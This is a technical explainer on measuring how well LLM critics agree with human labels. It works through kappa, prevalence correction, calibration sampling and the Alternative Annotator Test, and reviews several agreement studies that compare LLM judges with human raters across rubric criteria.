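| | Critic flags it | Critic does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a competitor | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not | 147 | 4,753 | 4,900 |
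| Total | 237 | 4,763 | 5,000 |

The critic is right on 4,843 answers, so its accuracy is 96.9 per cent. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only 90/237, or 38 per cent. To get kappa, the team first calculates the agreement expected by chance. Two "yes" labels would coincide by chance on 0.0474 × 0.02 of the answers and two "no" labels on 0.9526 × 0.98, for a total of 0.9345. Kappa is then (0.9686 − 0.9345) / (1 − 0.9345), or about 0.52.

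A useless critic that always answers "no" is right on 4,900 of the 5,000 answers, so its accuracy is higher, at 98 per cent. Its kappa is 0, because chance alone would also give 98 per cent agreement.

Kappa also falls when the event is rare, even if the critic's error rates stay the same. If 20 per cent of answers named a competitor, the same error rates would give a precision of 88 per cent and a kappa of 0.86. Two kappas are therefore hard to compare unless the prevalence is similar. This critic would fail a fixed threshold such as 0.6 when few answers name a competitor and pass it when 20 per cent do.

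The catch rate (also called sensitivity or recall) and the specificity (the share of harmless answers that the critic leaves alone) do not depend on prevalence in this way. Here the catch rate is 90 per cent and the specificity is 4,753/4,900, or 97 per cent. Tallyboard can use these rates, together with the precision, to decide what to do with the verdicts. A member of staff could read the 237 flagged answers and pick out the 90 real violations, but a gate that blocked all 237 would mostly block harmless answers.

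### Correcting the critic's count

The critic flags 4.74 per cent of answers, more than twice the true rate of 2 per cent. A team that knows how often its critic errs can correct the figure. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the fact that flags come from two sources, violations that the critic catches and harmless answers that it flags by mistake. With θ for the true prevalence, q₁ for the catch rate and q₀ for the specificity, the flagged share is:

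p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For Tallyboard, this gives (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.0174 / 0.87 = 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2 per cent. The correction applies only to the total and can't identify which 147 flags are wrong.

The result is exact here because the error rates come from the same 5,000 answers. Normally a team estimates them from a smaller set with human labels, called the calibration set. When a violation is rare, a small error in the specificity distorts the result most. If Tallyboard estimated the specificity at 96 per cent instead of 97, the formula would give a prevalence of 0.9 per cent, and at 98 per cent it would give 3.1 per cent. If the team estimated the catch rate at 80 or 100 per cent, the result would stay between 1.8 and 2.3 per cent.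 *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore adds a confidence interval to the corrected rate and proposes a way to allocate the calibration labels that narrows the interval.

The correction also needs a critic that is clearly better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires the critic to flag true cases more often than harmless ones, because otherwise the correction's denominator is zero or negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a catch rate of 60 per cent and a specificity of 55 per cent, the denominator is 0.60 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.15, so an error of one point in the flagged share changes the result by nearly seven points.

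Finally, the error rates must be the same in the calibration set as in the answers the team wants to count. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, using error rates measured on 164 pairs. The task was to say whether the two items in a pair were similar. The model found 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of the 94 others. Three false positives in 94 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 to about 9 per cent, so the researchers also resampled the error rates when they calculated their intervals. Resampling accounts for chance variation in the calibration set, but not for the possibility that the 65,704 pairs are harder to judge.

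Tallyboard would meet the same problem when it releases a new version of its assistant. It could reuse the old error rates if the critic errs equally often on the new answers, which only new labels can show. An alternative called PPI++ adjusts the human result directly:

θ = (human rate in the calibration set) + λ × (critic's rate in all answers − critic's rate in the calibration set)

The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. It doesn't require separate error rates, but the calibration answers must come from the version of the assistant that the team is measuring.

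### How many answers people must label

The precision of a catch rate depends on the number of true cases among the labelled answers. For a catch rate q and n true cases, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). To estimate a rate of 90 per cent to within 10 points, Tallyboard needs

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.1² ≈ 35

true cases. At a prevalence of 2 per cent, 35 cases take about 1,750 randomly drawn answers. A margin of 5 points would take about 6,900. The formula is rough for rates near 100 per cent, and 32 catches in 35 cases are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 78 to 97 per cent.

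An enriched sample, which deliberately contains more of the rare cases, saves most of this work. Suppose Tallyboard searches its 5,000 answers for any product name other than its own and finds one in 400. People then label 200 of these and 200 of the rest:

| | Another product name | No other product name |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in total | 400 | 4,600 |
| Answers labelled | 200 | 200 |
| Answers that each label stands for | 2 | 23 |
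| Violations found | 49 | 0 |
| Violations the critic caught | 44 | 0 |
| Harmless answers the critic flagged | 60 | 1 |

With 400 labels, the team has 49 true cases instead of the 8 it could expect from a random draw, but the sample no longer resembles the traffic. In the raw sample, the critic wrongly flags 61 of 351 harmless answers, or 17 per cent. Reweighting corrects this by counting each label once for every answer it represents. Of the 61 wrongly flagged answers, 60 then count twice and one counts 23 times, so the critic wrongly flags 143 of 4,902 harmless answers, or 2.9 per cent. Its reweighted precision is 88/231, or 38 per cent, the same as in the full set.

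The large weight also makes the estimated catch rate sensitive to a single missed violation. If one violation that the critic missed had turned up among the 200 answers without a product name, it would have counted as 23 and lowered the estimate from 90 to 73 per cent. The search should therefore be broad enough to leave almost no violations outside it. It should also not depend on the critic, because people who label only the answers that the critic flags can measure its precision but never see the violations it missed.

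### When people disagree

The calculations so far treat the human label as the truth. To test that assumption, a team has at least two people independently label some of the same answers, then applies the same statistic to their labels. The result is the human baseline. In *iRULER*, both tutors scored 24 of the 96 essays to measure it. A critic's kappa of 0.5 on tone is poor if two people reach 0.9, but close to human agreement if they reach 0.55. A low baseline can also mean that the criterion is unclear, as Tallyboard's tone criterion was before the company decided whether it wanted a friendly opening. People may change the criterion while they grade, so the team should measure the baseline after the wording has settled.

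A critic can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, because agreement between two people is lowered by the mistakes of both. Suppose several people each judge a pass-or-fail criterion correctly 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 68 per cent of answers (0.8² + 0.2²). A perfect critic would agree with each of them on 80 per cent of answers, and with the majority of three on about 90 per cent.

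Critics do exceed the baseline in practice. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaced one of three human labels per item with a model's label and measured how agreement within the panel changed. In the main setting, models qualified as a replacement in 71 combinations of model and dataset, and in 49 of these, agreement was higher with the model on the panel than without it. On one dataset, of small photographs with known correct labels, people were right 94 per cent of the time. Eight of the nine model set-ups at least that accurate qualified, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

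Higher agreement is still weaker evidence than a correct label. If Tallyboard's staff and the critic both overlook a competitor's nickname, they agree on a wrong verdict, and comparing their verdicts can't reveal the error. Very low human agreement causes a different problem. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random could qualify to replace human raters once human agreement fell below 0.1 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for any number of raters. They advise against testing a replacement when human agreement is below 0.2.

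### The Alternative Annotator Test

A human baseline gives a team something to compare the critic with, but no rule for how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, supply such a rule. Their test asks whether the critic represents a group of people at least about as well as one of its own members does. It requires three or more people who label the same answers, usually 50 to 100 of them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo from Tallyboard's support team label 100 answers for tone. The test then runs as follows:

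1. Leave out one person, for instance Cleo. For each answer, calculate the share of the remaining people whose label the critic matches, and the share whose label Cleo matches. If Ana, Ben and the critic give the export answer level 2 and Cleo gives it level 3, the critic gets 1 and Cleo gets 0. (For scores on a continuous scale, the test uses the distance from the others' scores.)
2. Count how often each side does at least as well as the other. Say the critic is closer on 20 answers, Cleo is closer on 15, and they tie on 65. A tie counts for both, so the critic's advantage probability is 0.85 and Cleo's is 0.80.
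3. Test whether the critic's probability is higher than Cleo's minus an allowance ε. The allowance reflects that a critic is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With 0.15, a paired t-test gives a t value of −3.4 and a p-value of about 0.0005, so the critic beats Cleo.
4. Do the same with Ana and then Ben left out, and tighten the threshold for the p-values, because three tests offer three chances of a false result. The test uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins to 5 per cent.
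5. Divide the number of wins by the number of people. The critic passes if this winning rate is at least 0.5, which with three people means beating two of them.

The average of the critic's advantage probabilities can be used to rank several critics, since it also reflects how large the wins are.

The result depends heavily on the allowance, ε. Without it, the critic's small lead over Cleo would be far from significant (t = −0.8). When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models, nearly all comparisons failed with ε below 0.05 and nearly all passed with ε above 0.3. A team should therefore choose ε before it sees the results. It should also report the human agreement, because weak annotators are easier to beat.

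A model can pass the test on one criterion in a rubric and fail on another. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on the SummEval ratings of news summaries, with no examples in the prompt. None passed when the four criteria were pooled, but when each was tested separately, five passed on coherence, three on relevance, one on consistency and none on fluency. The pooled result alone would not have shown which criteria the models passed or failed on. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

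Mistral-7B, a small model, was the only one to pass on consistency, although its scores had a correlation of just 0.10 with the human scores. GPT-4o failed despite a correlation of 0.62. Mistral nearly always tied because people had given 89 per cent of the summaries a 5 for consistency, and it gave a 5 to 97 per cent. A critic that always gives a 5 would also pass. Similarly, a critic that never finds a competitor would tie with careful staff on 98 per cent of Tallyboard's answers.

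Calderon and colleagues address this by weighting each answer by the inverse of how common its majority label is. If 2 of 100 answers name a competitor, each of those gets a weight of 50 and each of the others about 1. Together the two answers carry half the total weight, and by the paper's formula the effective sample shrinks from 100 answers to about 8. Weighting exposes the lazy critic in principle, but Tallyboard would still need a sample enriched with violations to have enough of them to test.

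The same people must also label every answer, which is awkward for a support team that works in shifts. The newer test by Omar and colleagues drops this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, replaces one label with the critic's, and compares agreement in the two panels. The critic passes if the replacement very probably raises disagreement by no more than 10 per cent, so human agreement of 0.6 may fall to 0.56, and agreement of 0.9 to 0.89. About 100 items were often enough.

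Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35 per cent of the combinations, or 47 per cent when each could use its best prompt. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. No model passed on a dataset about persuasiveness. Even good recent models therefore need to be tested on the particular criterion they will judge.

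### Whether the critic keeps the criteria apart

A critic can agree fairly well with people on tone and on relevance and still be scoring one general impression twice. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, designed a check for this problem in psychological tests. It needs at least two traits, here the criteria, and at least two methods of measuring them, here people and the critic. A matrix then shows the correlation between every pair of measurements. Tallyboard's might look like this, with invented figures:

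| | People: tone | People: relevance | Critic: tone | Critic: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: tone | (0.80) | | | |
| People: relevance | 0.25 | (0.85) | | |
| Critic: tone | **0.55** | 0.30 | (0.90) | |
| Critic: relevance | 0.35 | **0.60** | 0.70 | (0.92) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, meaning the correlation between a measurement and a repeat of it, such as a second person's scores or a second run of the critic. The bold figures are correlations between people's scores and the critic's on the same criterion. Campbell and Fiske first require the bold figures to be clearly above zero, which they are. They must also be higher than the correlations between different criteria judged by different methods, and 0.55 and 0.60 are higher than 0.30 and 0.35. A team that applied only these two tests would accept the critic.

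The bold figures should also exceed the correlations between different criteria judged by the same method. The human scores meet this requirement, with a correlation of 0.25 between tone and relevance. The critic's scores don't, because its tone scores correlate more strongly with its own relevance scores (0.70) than with people's tone scores (0.55). Finally, the criteria should relate to each other in the same pattern whoever judges them. Two criteria are too few to form a pattern, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a related guideline that compares the average level of these correlations. Tone and relevance correlate much more strongly in the critic's scores than in the human scores, which is what a halo effect would look like.

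This conclusion depends on the human scores. With the critic's scores alone, 0.70 could mean that relevant answers really do tend to have a better tone. Campbell and Fiske recount that Thorndike inferred halo in 1920 from a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices, because it seemed unreasonably high. Campbell and Fiske wanted firmer evidence than common sense. In most of the older studies they re-examined, the method of measurement strongly influenced the results. For example, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

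The two methods should also be as different as possible. Campbell and Fiske regard agreement between very similar methods as reliability and agreement between very different ones as validity. A second LLM with the same prompt is closer to a repeat of the first than an independent check, so agreement between two LLMs can't substitute for agreement with people.

Marsh and colleagues note that plain correlations mix real relationships with measurement error and that the original guidelines include no significance tests. Error matters here because people's scores are noisier than the critic's, which lowers every correlation involving people's scores. A simple correction divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The critic's 0.70 becomes 0.77, and the bold figures become 0.65 and 0.68, so the critic still fails. Marsh and colleagues go further, estimating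 the correlations from several indicators of each trait and formally testing each guideline. Their illustration uses data from 18,047 students, far more cases than a company is likely to label.

Even a well-estimated matrix shows only that the critic's scores for two criteria are correlated. To find out why, researchers alter one quality of a text and check which scores change.

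## Agreement studies covering many criteria

In an agreement study, people and critics rate the same texts on the same criteria, and researchers compare the ratings criterion by criterion. This shows where a critic differs from people and in which direction, but not who is right. Matching ratings also don't show that the critic judged the quality described in the criterion. For example, a critic could mark down the tone of the Tallyboard answer because of Gridmark and still match a rater who did the same.

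### Nine questions about IT-help dialogues

*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict how satisfied a particular person would be with a chatbot from an LLM's judgments on narrower criteria. The work first appeared in 2024 and the LLM was GPT-3.5, so its raw figures are out of date. The dialogues were about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. For training data, GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of 250 dialogues, and three of 24 professional annotators rated each one. After the team dropped texts that weren't really dialogues, 741 ratings remained. For the test, 13 of the same annotators talked to the chatbots themselves and rated their own 223 conversations.

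The annotators answered nine questions, eight of them on a scale from 1 to 4. The critic got the same questions in per-criterion calls. Its raw score was the average of the possible answers weighted by their probabilities, as in G-Eval. These are the results on the real dialogues, with the error (root mean squared error) in scale points:

| Question | What it asks | Correlation, raw | Correlation, calibrated | Error, raw | Error, calibrated |
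|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How satisfied would the user be? | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Naturalness | Could an intelligent human have written the replies? | 0.18 | 0.32 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| Grounding | Can the references answer the user's questions? | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Citation presence | How many claims have a citation? | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Citation suitability | How many citations support their claims? | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
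| Citation optimality | Were better sources available? | 0.19 | 0.39 | 1.10 | 0.79 |
| Redundancy | Are the replies free of repetition? | 0.03 | 0.28 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| Conciseness | Could the replies have been shorter? | 0.06 | 0.32 | 1.24 | 0.69 |
| Efficiency | Was the number of turns right? | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.23 |

The raw critic did best on citation presence, which takes little more than counting. With so few dialogues, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.15 either way, so the critic did clearly better on citation presence than on redundancy, but not clearly better than on citation suitability, the question closest to Tallyboard's citation criterion. People gave the dialogues an average of about 3.5 out of 4 on redundancy, so an error of 1.73 means that the critic mostly scored them far lower. The efficiency figures mean little because, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge,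 the answers don't form a scale. Answer 1 means the dialogue needed fewer turns, answer 2 means it needed more, and answer 3 means the number was right.

The calibrated figures come from a small neural network that learns how each annotator answers. People used the satisfaction scale so differently that no single set of scores could match them all. For rater a, the network works as follows:

1. It takes the critic's probabilities for every answer to every question as one list of numbers, x.
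2. It passes the list through two layers. The first computes z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1; x]), and the second does the same to z₁ with its own weights to give z₂. The weights W₁ are common to all raters, W₁ᵃ belong to rater a alone, and σ is a fixed curve that lets the network learn relationships other than straight lines.
3. For question i, it turns z₂ into probabilities for that rater's answers, softmax((Vᵢ + Vᵢᵃ)[1; z₂]), again with common and personal weights. The softmax function makes the probabilities add up to 1.
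4. It predicts the average answer, again weighted by the probabilities.

The network first trains on all nine questions, then only on the one it has to predict. It can therefore use the critic's verdicts on citations or length to predict satisfaction.

This raised the correlation for satisfaction from 0.14 to 0.35 and cut the error from 0.90 to 0.42. The raw critic had done worse than always guessing the average, which gives an error of 0.82. But the two calibrated figures are inconsistent. If ratings have a standard deviation s and predictions correlate with them at r, the error can't be lower than s√(1 − r²). With s at about 0.8 and r at 0.35, that minimum is 0.75, well above the reported 0.42. The figures could be compatible if the correlation were an average of separate correlations for each rater, but Hashemi and colleagues describe it as covering all combinations of dialogue and rater.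 The correlation is the safer guide to how well the method ranks dialogues, and 0.35 is modest.

The team removed parts of the method one at a time to find out what the gain depended on. Without the personal weights, the correlation for satisfaction fell from 0.35 to 0.20. It fell to 0.08 without citation presence and to 0.16 without efficiency, but removing redundancy made almost no difference. A network that used only the critic's answer on satisfaction reached 0.21, so the other eight questions helped. Oddly, the eight questions left after removing citation presence did worse than satisfaction alone. The network may have been unstable with so little training data, in which case these drops are a poor measure of how much each question matters.

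In an "oracle" test, the network also received the rater's own answers to the other eight questions. The correlation for satisfaction on real dialogues rose to 0.72, and was still 0.63 without the critic's probabilities. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that the questions cover most of what matters to satisfaction and that the main weakness is the critic's answers. But the same person gave all nine answers, and a general impression of the dialogue would also make them predict one another (the halo effect). On the synthetic dialogues, which had several raters each, a network without personal weights reached 0.48 with the rater's own answers and 0.36 with other people's. Some of the high correlation in the oracle test therefore reflects the individual rater's taste or general impression.

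### Nine panels with newer critics

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, published in September 2026 and extended in October, Rao and Callison-Burch tested far newer critics on a wider range of texts. They drew 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from seven public datasets with human labels and grouped them into nine panels. Three of the critics (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) were fast, cheap LLMs. The other two (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider) were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. All five received the same wording for each criterion and no examples.

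Seven panels use mostly ordered levels. For these, the table gives the average quadratic-weighted kappa among Jev and the three LLMs, between these four and the human labels, and between one human rater and the others:

| Panel | Texts | Critics with one another | Critics with labels | One rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Essays by learners of English | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
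| FED-Turn | Single chatbot replies | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FED-Dialogue | Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| HelpSteer2 | Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| LFQA | Answers to questions from Reddit | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| USR Topical-Chat | Replies based on a fact | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| USR PersonaChat | Replies based on a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On four of the six panels with a human baseline, the critics agreed with the labels more than one person agreed with the other people. This alone doesn't show that the critics are better judges than people. On every panel, the critics also agreed with one another more than with the labels. Noise in the labels or a tendency the critics share could cause this.

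Jev and the three LLMs were all more severe than people, scoring lower on average on every panel except Topical-Chat. The gap was widest on the learners' essays, where Luna scored 1.28 levels too low on a five-level scale and Gemini 0.77. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded the labels up whenever the two raters' average fell halfway between levels, which accounts for about 0.23 of a level.

Luna's level matched the label for only 14 per cent of essays. When the researchers added one level to all its verdicts, agreement rose to 47 per cent, close to the 51 per cent between the two human raters. Gemini's agreement rose from 30 to 60 per cent. The critics had ranked the essays fairly well but graded them too harshly, which a team can correct once it has human labels.

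### Why the same critic does well on one criterion and badly on another

The essays also show how much agreement varies within one rubric. The table compares Gemini, the best of the three LLMs on this panel, with the labels, and one human rater with the other:

| Criterion | Same level, Gemini | Same level, human | Weighted kappa, Gemini | Weighted kappa, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 40% | 45% | 0.26 | 0.44 |
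| Conventions | 34% | 48% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Syntax | 32% | 53% | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Vocabulary | 30% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Phraseology | 25% | 51% | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Grammar | 19% | 50% | 0.23 | 0.49 |

Jev and all three LLMs matched the labels most often on cohesion and least often on grammar. Luna's exact agreement on grammar was under 2 per cent. The ranking of criteria depends on the statistic, though, because Gemini's kappa was highest on conventions and only fourth on cohesion.

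Rao and Callison-Burch trace the difference to the level descriptions. The cohesion levels are described by features a reader can find in an essay, such as transitional words. The grammar levels differ only in the quantity of errors: "throughout", "many", "some", "minimal" and "few or no errors". How many errors count as "some" depends on whose essays the rater has in mind. The human raters had trained on essays by learners in grades 8 to 12. The critics had only the rubric's text, which described the top level as "native-like facility", so they may have held the learners to a native speaker's standard.

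The Decider's result doesn't fit this explanation. Given the same text, it matched the labels on 51 per cent of essay verdicts in one of its two answer formats, as often as a human rater did. Its disclosed training data don't include these essays by name. A critic can evidently reach the raters' standard without being given a description of it, and nobody has explained how.

The criterion "engaging" allows a cleaner comparison because its wording was the same for two sets of dialogue replies. Gemini matched the label on 63 per cent of the Topical-Chat replies but 23 per cent of the PersonaChat ones. Raising its verdicts by one level increased agreement to 80 per cent on PersonaChat but reduced it to 41 per cent on Topical-Chat. People gave the top level in 59 per cent of their PersonaChat ratings and 35 per cent of their Topical-Chat ratings, so they may have judged each reply against others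 in its set. If Tallyboard validated its tone criterion on answers about exports, it would need new labels before using the critic on complaints, even with the same wording and model.

A briefly worded criterion may also leave its standard unstated. For whole dialogues, one criterion was "The system discusses topics in depth", with the levels "No", "Somewhat" and "Yes". Jev and the three LLMs each matched the label on 4 per cent of dialogues, against 58 per cent for a human rater. People may have judged depth against what can be expected of a conversation with a chatbot. The comparison covers only 25 dialogues, so the figures are rough, but the gap is too wide to be due to sampling chance.

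### When the label measures something else

A critic can also disagree with a label because the label doesn't measure what the criterion describes. In HelpSteer2, people rated assistant replies for correctness, among other things. The correctness labels correlate at 0.94 with those for overall helpfulness, which suggests that the raters either checked few facts or treated a wrong answer as useless. The critics' kappa with the labels was between 0.16 and 0.30 for correctness, and between 0.58 and 0.69 for verbosity, the amount of detail in a reply.

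On HelpSteer2, a program that ignored the reply and always gave the most frequent level for each criterion matched 60.0 per cent of the labels, more than most of the critics did. Gemini matched 54.6 per cent, Jev 48.6, DeepSeek 46.8 and Luna 39.2. Their kappas show that these critics did detect differences between replies, but a team choosing among them by accuracy would be ranking critics that all scored below the constant guess. The Decider matched 63.1 per cent, but its lead over the constant guess could be due to chance, and its training data included HelpSteer2's labels.

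On LFQA, the raters gave 50 of 120 answers the top factuality level, "Entirely accurate", while Jev gave it to 12 of the 118 it scored. One answer contained the false claim that an SD card "doesn't require a power supply". Two of three raters still called the answer entirely accurate, while Jev and the LLM critics chose "Partially accurate", and Gemini's explanation identified the false claim. The critics were right by the wording of the rubric, but the comparison counts their verdicts as errors. Tuning a critic to match these labels would teach it to overlook such mistakes.

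Judges sometimes score replies on a criterion that doesn't apply. One Topical-Chat criterion is whether a reply makes good use of the fact supplied with it, but in 18 cases the dataset supplied no fact. People passed all 18 replies, and each LLM critic failed 12 or 13. Neither verdict measures how well a reply used a fact, so the agreement figure reflects only how people and LLMs handle a missing one. Tallyboard would get the same kind of meaningless disagreement if it scored answers without citations on its citation criterion.

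### Chemistry answers and physicians' labels

The other two panels use pass-or-fail criteria. RiceChem has chemistry exam answers marked by teaching assistants. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, has verdicts from physicians on 34 criteria, so researchers can check a critic's grading against that of doctors. The errors of the three LLMs were as follows:

| Critic | RiceChem: accuracy | RiceChem: fails it passed | RiceChem: passes it failed | HealthBench: accuracy | HealthBench: fails it passed | HealthBench: passes it failed |
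|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 78% | 30% | 17% | 70% | 17% | 40% |
| Gemini | 76% | 21% | 26% | 80% | 22% | 19% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 30% | 14% | 76% | 24% | 23% |

Luna graded chemistry leniently and health strictly. A model's severity therefore isn't fixed, and measuring it on one of Tallyboard's four criteria wouldn't show how severe the model is on the other three.

On the 50 HealthBench pairs judged by at least three physicians, one physician matched the majority of the others 87 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval from 80 to 93. Jev and the LLMs scored between 73 and 84 per cent on these pairs, and the Decider scored about 90. None of the differences from the physicians was statistically significant, though with 50 pairs only a large one could have been. Over all 406 pairs, the physicians' figure was 98.1 per cent, which would put every critic far behind. That figure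 is inflated because only two physicians judged each of the other 356 pairs, and the sample excluded ties, so the two always agreed.

The panel has about 12 pairs per criterion, too few to validate criteria individually. Its results do suggest that criteria requiring something to be absent need special care. One such criterion passes a reply if it contains no inaccuracies that could lead to harm. Jev's accuracy on this criterion fell by 31 points when Rao and Callison-Burch gave it a general instruction that defines a pass as something being present in the reply, though they measured this on at most 13 pairs. The same instruction could also lower accuracy on Tallyboard's competitor criterion, which an answer passes by leaving something out.

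### Errors that critics share

If critics made independent mistakes, a second critic could catch many of the first one's. To test this, Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts on each panel with levels, 84 in all. The three LLMs repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these cases, or 96 per cent.

Some repetition would happen anyway, since critics that all score low will often choose the same wrong level. To estimate how much, the researchers calculated how often each LLM gave that wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and label, and they expected 50 per cent repetition. The LLMs repeated 87 per cent of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 48 per cent. More expensive models from the same three vendors repeated 95 per cent of Jev's errors, though the study didn't include any vendor's top model.

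An "error" is a difference from the label, and the label is often unreliable. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on panels with several raters, 62 were on texts the raters disagreed about. In many of these cases, the critics may have agreed with a minority of the raters. These errors still matter to a team that wants the majority's verdict, because adding a second critic won't reveal them.

Combining critics added little accuracy. The median verdict of several critics was never significantly more accurate than the best single critic. The researchers also simulated a cascade, in which a decision model judges everything and passes its least confident verdicts to an LLM. With Jev as the decision model, the cascade beat the best single critic by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same data used to measure the gain.

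Cascades and decision models save money. Judging all nine panels cost 6 cents with Jev, $1.84 with Luna, $4.18 with DeepSeek and $20.59 with Gemini. Jev was significantly less accurate in only 4 of 27 comparisons with an LLM on a panel, and significantly more accurate in another 4. Tallyboard might sensibly use a second critic to lower its bill, but it needs people to find out where its critic is wrong.

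### Whole-rubric and per-criterion calls

The LLM critics judged the panels once in per-criterion calls and again, eight days later, in whole-rubric calls. The main results hardly changed:

| Result | Per-criterion calls | Whole-rubric calls |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, out of 27, in which an LLM's accuracy differed significantly from Jev's | 8 | 7 |
| Panels, out of 7, on which critics agreed more with one another than with labels | 7 | 7 |
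| Panels, out of 7, on which Jev and all three LLMs scored low | 6 | 6 |
| LLM verdicts that repeated Jev's confident errors | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| Cost of Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek, as multiples of Jev's | 29, 325, 66 | 16, 182, 54 |

Judging the whole rubric in one call reduced the cost by about 45 per cent for Luna and Gemini and by 18 per cent for DeepSeek, whose requests went through a different mix of providers in the second run. Small differences in the verdicts may be due to chance, since Luna gave the same verdict on only 71 of 82 pairs when it judged them twice with the same settings.

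These totals suggest that a team with a tight budget can start by scoring the whole rubric in one call, and use separate calls only for criteria on which the single call agrees less well with people. The totals don't settle the argument about halo, because detecting it requires the correlations between criteria, as in Campbell and Fiske's matrix.

### Six safety criteria without human labels

LLM judges don't always agree with one another. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (May 2026), Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues had six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge GPT-4o-mini's answers on six yes-or-no criteria. Of the requests, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions such as hiring, and 56 concerned violence, crime or self-harm. No people rated the answers, so the study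 measures only whether the judges agree with one another.

The table gives raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha for the English answers:

| Criterion | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is helpful | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Is safe | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
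| Gives warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Explains its decision | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Is culturally sensitive | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

Alpha for refusal was low on advice because hardly any of those answers were refusals. Refusals were common in the violence set, where alpha reached 0.90.

The disagreement about safety arose instead because the critics applied different policies, and the question "Is the response safe?" didn't specify which one to use. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe because it held that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while the other critics mostly passed the same answers. Tallyboard would get the same split if its judges had to decide whether a mention of Gridmark was "appropriate" using a rubric that left out the policy.

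Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested whether each critic gave the same verdict after they translated an answer into five languages or rephrased it. Gemini marked one Hindi translation as unsafe because it lacked warnings but passed the English original, which also lacked them. The researchers read Gemini's verdicts in both languages and concluded that it detected suitable content more reliably than missing content. It also interpreted "explanation" sometimes as reasons and sometimes as evidence. When answers were rephrased, each critic's agreement with itself on "explanation" was low, with an alpha of 0.24 to 0.47. Some of the changed verdicts may be correct, because the rewrites deliberately varied length, confidence and hedging, and a shortened answer can lose its explanation.

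### Which kinds of criterion agree best

Across these studies, critics tend to agree most with people, or with one another, when a criterion concerns something a reader can find in the text, such as the amount of detail in a reply, whether claims have citations or whether the answer is a refusal. They agree least when the verdict depends on an unstated comparison or policy, as with depth, cultural sensitivity and the safety of financial advice.

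A model's scores can differ from people's even when a criterion is easy to see in the text. Redundancy and conciseness are as visible as verbosity, yet GPT-3.5's scores for them were almost unrelated to people's. Newer models may be better at judging length, but the texts and the wording also differed, so the comparison can't establish that.

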